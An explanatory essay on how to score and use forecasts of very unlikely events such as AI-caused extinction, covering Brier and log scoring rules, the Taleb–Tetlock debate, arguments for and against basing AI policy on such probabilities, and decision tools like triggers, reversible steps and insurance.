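In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2100, and the groups' records on other unlikely events give little reason to trust one over the other, because a record of ordinary length contains very little information about how accurate a group's small probabilities are.

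If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none happens (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If each has a 0.1% chance, there is a 90% chance that none happens. Seeing none happen therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 2.5. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a 71% chance of being right.

Much larger samples can also fail to show which forecast is better. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares a forecast of 1 in 1,000 with a forecast of 1 in 3,000 across 10,000 cells, each covering a small area and a range of magnitudes over a fixed period. The test favours one forecast only if the difference in scores is too large to put down to chance. It favours the higher forecast if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower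 one if fewer than two do. If 1 in 1,000 is exactly right, about ten cells will have an earthquake on average, and the count will exceed 12 only about 21% of the time, so the test will usually be inconclusive.

People who forecast AI don't have 10,000 independent questions, and they may wait decades for answers about slow changes. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and nuclear-weapons status. Some of the questions became fully resolvable only in 2022.

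### Two ways to score a forecast

Someone who rules out an event that has a 1% chance can get an almost perfect score or an infinitely bad one, depending on the scoring rule.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the average score is

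*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster has no control over *q*(1 − *q*), so (*p* − *q*)² is the average penalty for a wrong forecast. If an event has a 1% chance, the penalty for forecasting 0% is 0.01², or 0.0001. The penalty is the same for forecasting a 51% chance of heads on a fair coin.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that if the events are independent, a forecaster's log scores add up to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the full set of outcomes. If an event they gave a probability of zero happens, their total therefore falls to minus infinity, and later forecasts cannot raise it.

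Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The rules differ in how they penalize mistakes. The table shows the average penalty for various forecasts of an event whose true chance is 1%.

| Forecast | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.0001 | 0.082 |
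| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, the expected Brier penalty for forecasting 10% instead of 1% is 81 times the penalty for forecasting 0%. Under the log score, forecasting 10% is slightly better than forecasting one in a million. Serafini and colleagues point out that, for any event less likely than not, a forecast of zero gets a better average Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. A tournament that uses Brier scores for rare events therefore favors people who round down to zero over people whose forecasts are somewhat too high.

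The log score has a drawback too, since one or two surprises can outweigh everything else in a forecaster's record. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) still prefers it for rare events with serious consequences, and gives drought in Britain as an example. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones. But neither rule can make up for missing evidence. If none of the 100 events happens, someone who said 0% every time gets a perfect score under both.

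### Taleb and Tetlock on probability and size

Taleb's main complaint is that forecasting tournaments score predictions of whether something will happen, while the harm usually depends on how large it is. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) retells a story about a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably rise. The manager is furious to find that the trader has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%. It will then probably rise, but the average change is a 2.3% fall.

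The same gap affects forecasts of disasters. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a loss above $1 billion. If a loss twice as large is always eight times rarer, losses above the threshold average $1.5 billion, and the expected loss from such disasters is $15 million. If a loss twice as large is only 2.2 times rarer, the average is about $8.3 billion and the expected loss is about $83 million. If it is only twice as rare, the average is infinite. A forecaster could get the 1% right without knowing which case applies.

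Writing about the Covid pandemic in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that pandemic deaths have such a heavy tail that predicting a single number is pointless. They say the Brier score suits yes-or-no questions but not the quantities behind them, and they call using tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade". They would rather study the tail itself, as the Netherlands does when it builds dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record.

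In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that the tournaments never had that purpose. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events they judged 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the winning methods had Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of competitors and control groups. Tetlock and colleagues concede that skill may fall towards zero as events become rarer, but they add that nobody has tested where this happens, so Taleb can't know either.

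Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb can't avoid using probabilities. He would limit strict precaution to risks that can multiply and spread through a whole system, and he accepts that some claims of such risks are frivolous. To decide which claims are frivolous, somebody has to judge how likely the risks are. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues propose that forecasters estimate the chances and policymakers decide how high a chance justifies an alarm.

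Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reject this compromise in *The Probability Conflation*. They point out that an estimate of a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, but an estimate of the size of a loss can be wrong by an infinite amount. The probability and size of a loss can also move in opposite directions. If the chance of a loss above $1 billion falls from 2% to 1% while the average size of such losses rises from $1.2 billion to $5 billion, the expected loss rises from $24 million to $50 million. They also ask what anyone would do differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea moved from 15% to 17%.

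Taleb and Tetlock disagree about what their joint paper achieved. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) is about the gap between yes-or-no bets and losses of varying size. Tetlock now describes it as a failed attempt to combine their approaches, while Taleb says it showed that the approaches can't be combined when tails are heavy.

Taleb is right that a good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that someone can estimate the size of a disaster. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that no proper scoring rule can reliably detect a forecast whose tail is wrong, because such a forecast can score almost as well as a correct one. They propose checking separately whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as the forecast implied, and whether those that pass it do so by as much as the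 forecast implied. Rainfall records contain enough extreme days for such a check, but AI has no similar record. Even Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most of its clients' questions need a full range of outcomes and an explanation, not a single number.

Tetlock is right that knowing how much harm an event could do doesn't remove the need to estimate its probability. When the average loss from an event is finite, the expected loss is the event's probability multiplied by that average, so underestimating the probability tenfold also underestimates the expected loss tenfold. A move from 15% to 17% may well not change a decision, but larger changes can matter even when the event remains unlikely. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had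 risen from 1% to 10%. That rise could have justified a good deal of preparation.

The objection about size has less force against the tournament's questions on AI. A disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity can kill at most ten times as many people as the threshold requires, and the death toll of extinction is fixed if we count only the people alive at the time. But the lack of evidence about anyone's skill at forecasting very unlikely events is just as much a problem for these questions.

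### Should governments use extinction probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they start from the principle that a government should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Governments therefore need to justify any probability they act on, and Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to do so.

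A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, but arguably nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can also calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are, but nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions.

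They argue that no record could show this, using a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. One always reports that chance, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before the accurate one had a 95% chance of getting the better log score. With the Brier score, each would need to make about a trillion.

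Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes hides the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a chance below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event that rare, about 1,000 would be enough. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that result.

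Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling such errors undetectable. Their stronger point is that skill on the test questions would carry over only if those questions resembled AI extinction closely enough, and nobody knows which questions do. Tetlock has acknowledged part of this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which says that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk and proposes using other measures of judgement alongside accuracy.

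Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that get surveyed, and the log score's infinite penalty gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The best forecast under a proper scoring rule is the average, about 0.5%. This is 50 times the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because someone with those beliefs should use 0.5% as their probability.

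Numbers can also make people seem to agree about what matters when they don't. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the word only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They think the episode suggests that officials turn numbers back into vague feelings. But nobody would have noticed the disagreement if Khan had said only that she was optimistic. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped to run the tournament, similarly argues that people will keep debating these risks, and that forecasts let others track how beliefs about the risks and the possible remedies change.

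### Not knowing is not the same as being safe

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They consider restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

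Scott Alexander had already named a cruder version of this mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, he describes people who argue that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. He compares this to seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approach the Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't reduce the chance of an attack to 1%, because those possibilities are not equally likely.

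Alexander adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That rule isn't enough to set a probability here, because the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50% chance. Alexander's own estimate of 33% comes from thinking about AI in particular, and he asks Cowen to do the same.

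His criticism applies only partly to Narayanan and Kapoor. They agree that unique events can have probabilities, and they don't infer safety from ignorance. They argue that a weak estimate can't justify a costly policy. But their claim that restrictions are unnecessary needs its own evidence, which they leave to a later essay.

The philosopher Huw Price places the burden of proof on those who would dismiss a possible disaster. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that called on people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this principle when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

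Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

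A risk per flight isn't directly comparable to a risk over a century, but the two figures are very far apart. Even if the superforecasters' 0.38% were a thousand times too high, the true figure would be about one in 260,000, still far above Price's standard. So the argument for taking the risk seriously holds unless the estimates are wrong by a factor of tens of thousands.

The usual objection is Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version of the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomically large reward for handing over a wallet. If the promised reward is large enough, even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over the wallet. In the same way, Price's principle could let anyone stop anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that we should rely on experts to filter such claims, and that the probabilities people give for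 an AI disaster are far from tiny.

That answer assumes that the experts' probabilities are meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. The principle also applies to restricting AI: if restrictions might themselves increase the chance of extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, that possibility deserves the same attention. Price's argument convincingly supports studying the risk and preparing for it, because those steps cost little compared with the possible loss. But it doesn't settle whether a government should ban anything, and the more a measure costs or restricts people, the more evidence it needs.

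### Acting on a forecast that nobody can check

A decision-maker can often act without settling on a single probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The measure is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, since 0.2% × ½ × $1 trillion = $1 billion. Two officials who put the chance at 0.4% and 3% can therefore both support it. If the measure cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 2%, so they would have to argue about the forecast.

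Narayanan and Kapoor recommend less burdensome measures that make sense across a wide range of forecasts and help even if the risk is negligible. A requirement to report serious AI accidents might qualify, because the reports would also be useful for ordinary safety. But a measure chosen to suit everyone may be far too weak if the risk turns out to be high. The reader who commented on their essay suggested also checking that policies would help in that case.

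Reversible steps keep options open while people learn more. A company can release a model to a few customers before everyone else, and a government can pass a restriction that expires after a year unless legislators renew it. Both steps delay any benefits of the technology, and temporary rules often become permanent. Some decisions can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Waiting for evidence also helps only if the evidence arrives before the harm, and with extreme events it may not. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo use the term "delay fallacy" for the assumption that a decision should always wait because we will know more later.

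Decision-makers can also agree in advance on triggers, such as a test result that would halt a release, so that warnings are harder to explain away. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of finding good triggers by asking experts which earlier events would most change their forecasts of AI risk. For example, suppose a warning sign would appear before 80% of disasters but also 10% of the time when no disaster was coming. If the chance of disaster starts at 1%, seeing the sign raises it to 7.5%, and not seeing it lowers it to 0.2%.

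Triggers that catch more real threats also cause more false alarms. In an illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, skilled forecasters who want to catch 50% of real threats must accept alarms on 16% of harmless cases. To catch 99%, they must accept alarms on 90%. If ten out of 1,000 possible threats are real, catching five would cause about 160 false alarms, and catching nearly all ten would cause about 890. Less skilled forecasters would cause about 310 false alarms to catch the same five threats. These figures optimistically assume that forecasters are as good with rare threats as with common ones. Companies may also learn to pass the test that sets off a trigger without becoming safer.

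Reserves and insurance limit the damage from a disaster without requiring anyone to predict when it will happen. A hospital might keep enough trained staff to work without its AI systems for a week, though it would pay for them every year and might never need them. Insurance suits losses of unknown size better than a fixed bet does. Taleb compares a fixed bet on a "collapse" to health insurance that pays the same sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness costs to treat. But insurers charge more than the expected loss, usually cap what they will pay, and can fail when a disaster hits all their customers at once, and no insurance can compensate anyone for extinction. Tetlock and colleagues warn that serious preparation becomes expensive very quickly, so people still need at least a rough idea of the probabilities of different disasters to decide which to prepare for.

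### Questions to ask about someone else's forecast

1. What exactly would count as the event, by what date, and who would decide? "AI catastrophe" could mean a thousand deaths or eight billion.
2. What does the forecast assume? A date that assumes no slowdown is not a prediction of when something will happen.
3. Does the number come from counting cases, from a model or from judgement? A forecaster who can't explain it is asking for trust.
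4. How likely is the method to be wrong, and what would the forecaster believe without it?
5. How has the forecaster done on events of similar rarity? Success with events that had a 30% chance is weak evidence of skill with events that have a 0.3% chance.
6. Does the forecaster tend to be too sure? Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that they were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives.
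7. Does the forecast cover how large the effect would be? One of the forecasters interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* finds forecasts of mid-range quantities more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events.
8. Do other forecasts that seem to confirm it use the same data, or come from people who chose to answer because they were already worried?
9. What evidence would change the forecast, in which direction and by how much?
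10. Would you act differently if the probability were ten times higher or ten times lower? If not, you can decide without settling the number.
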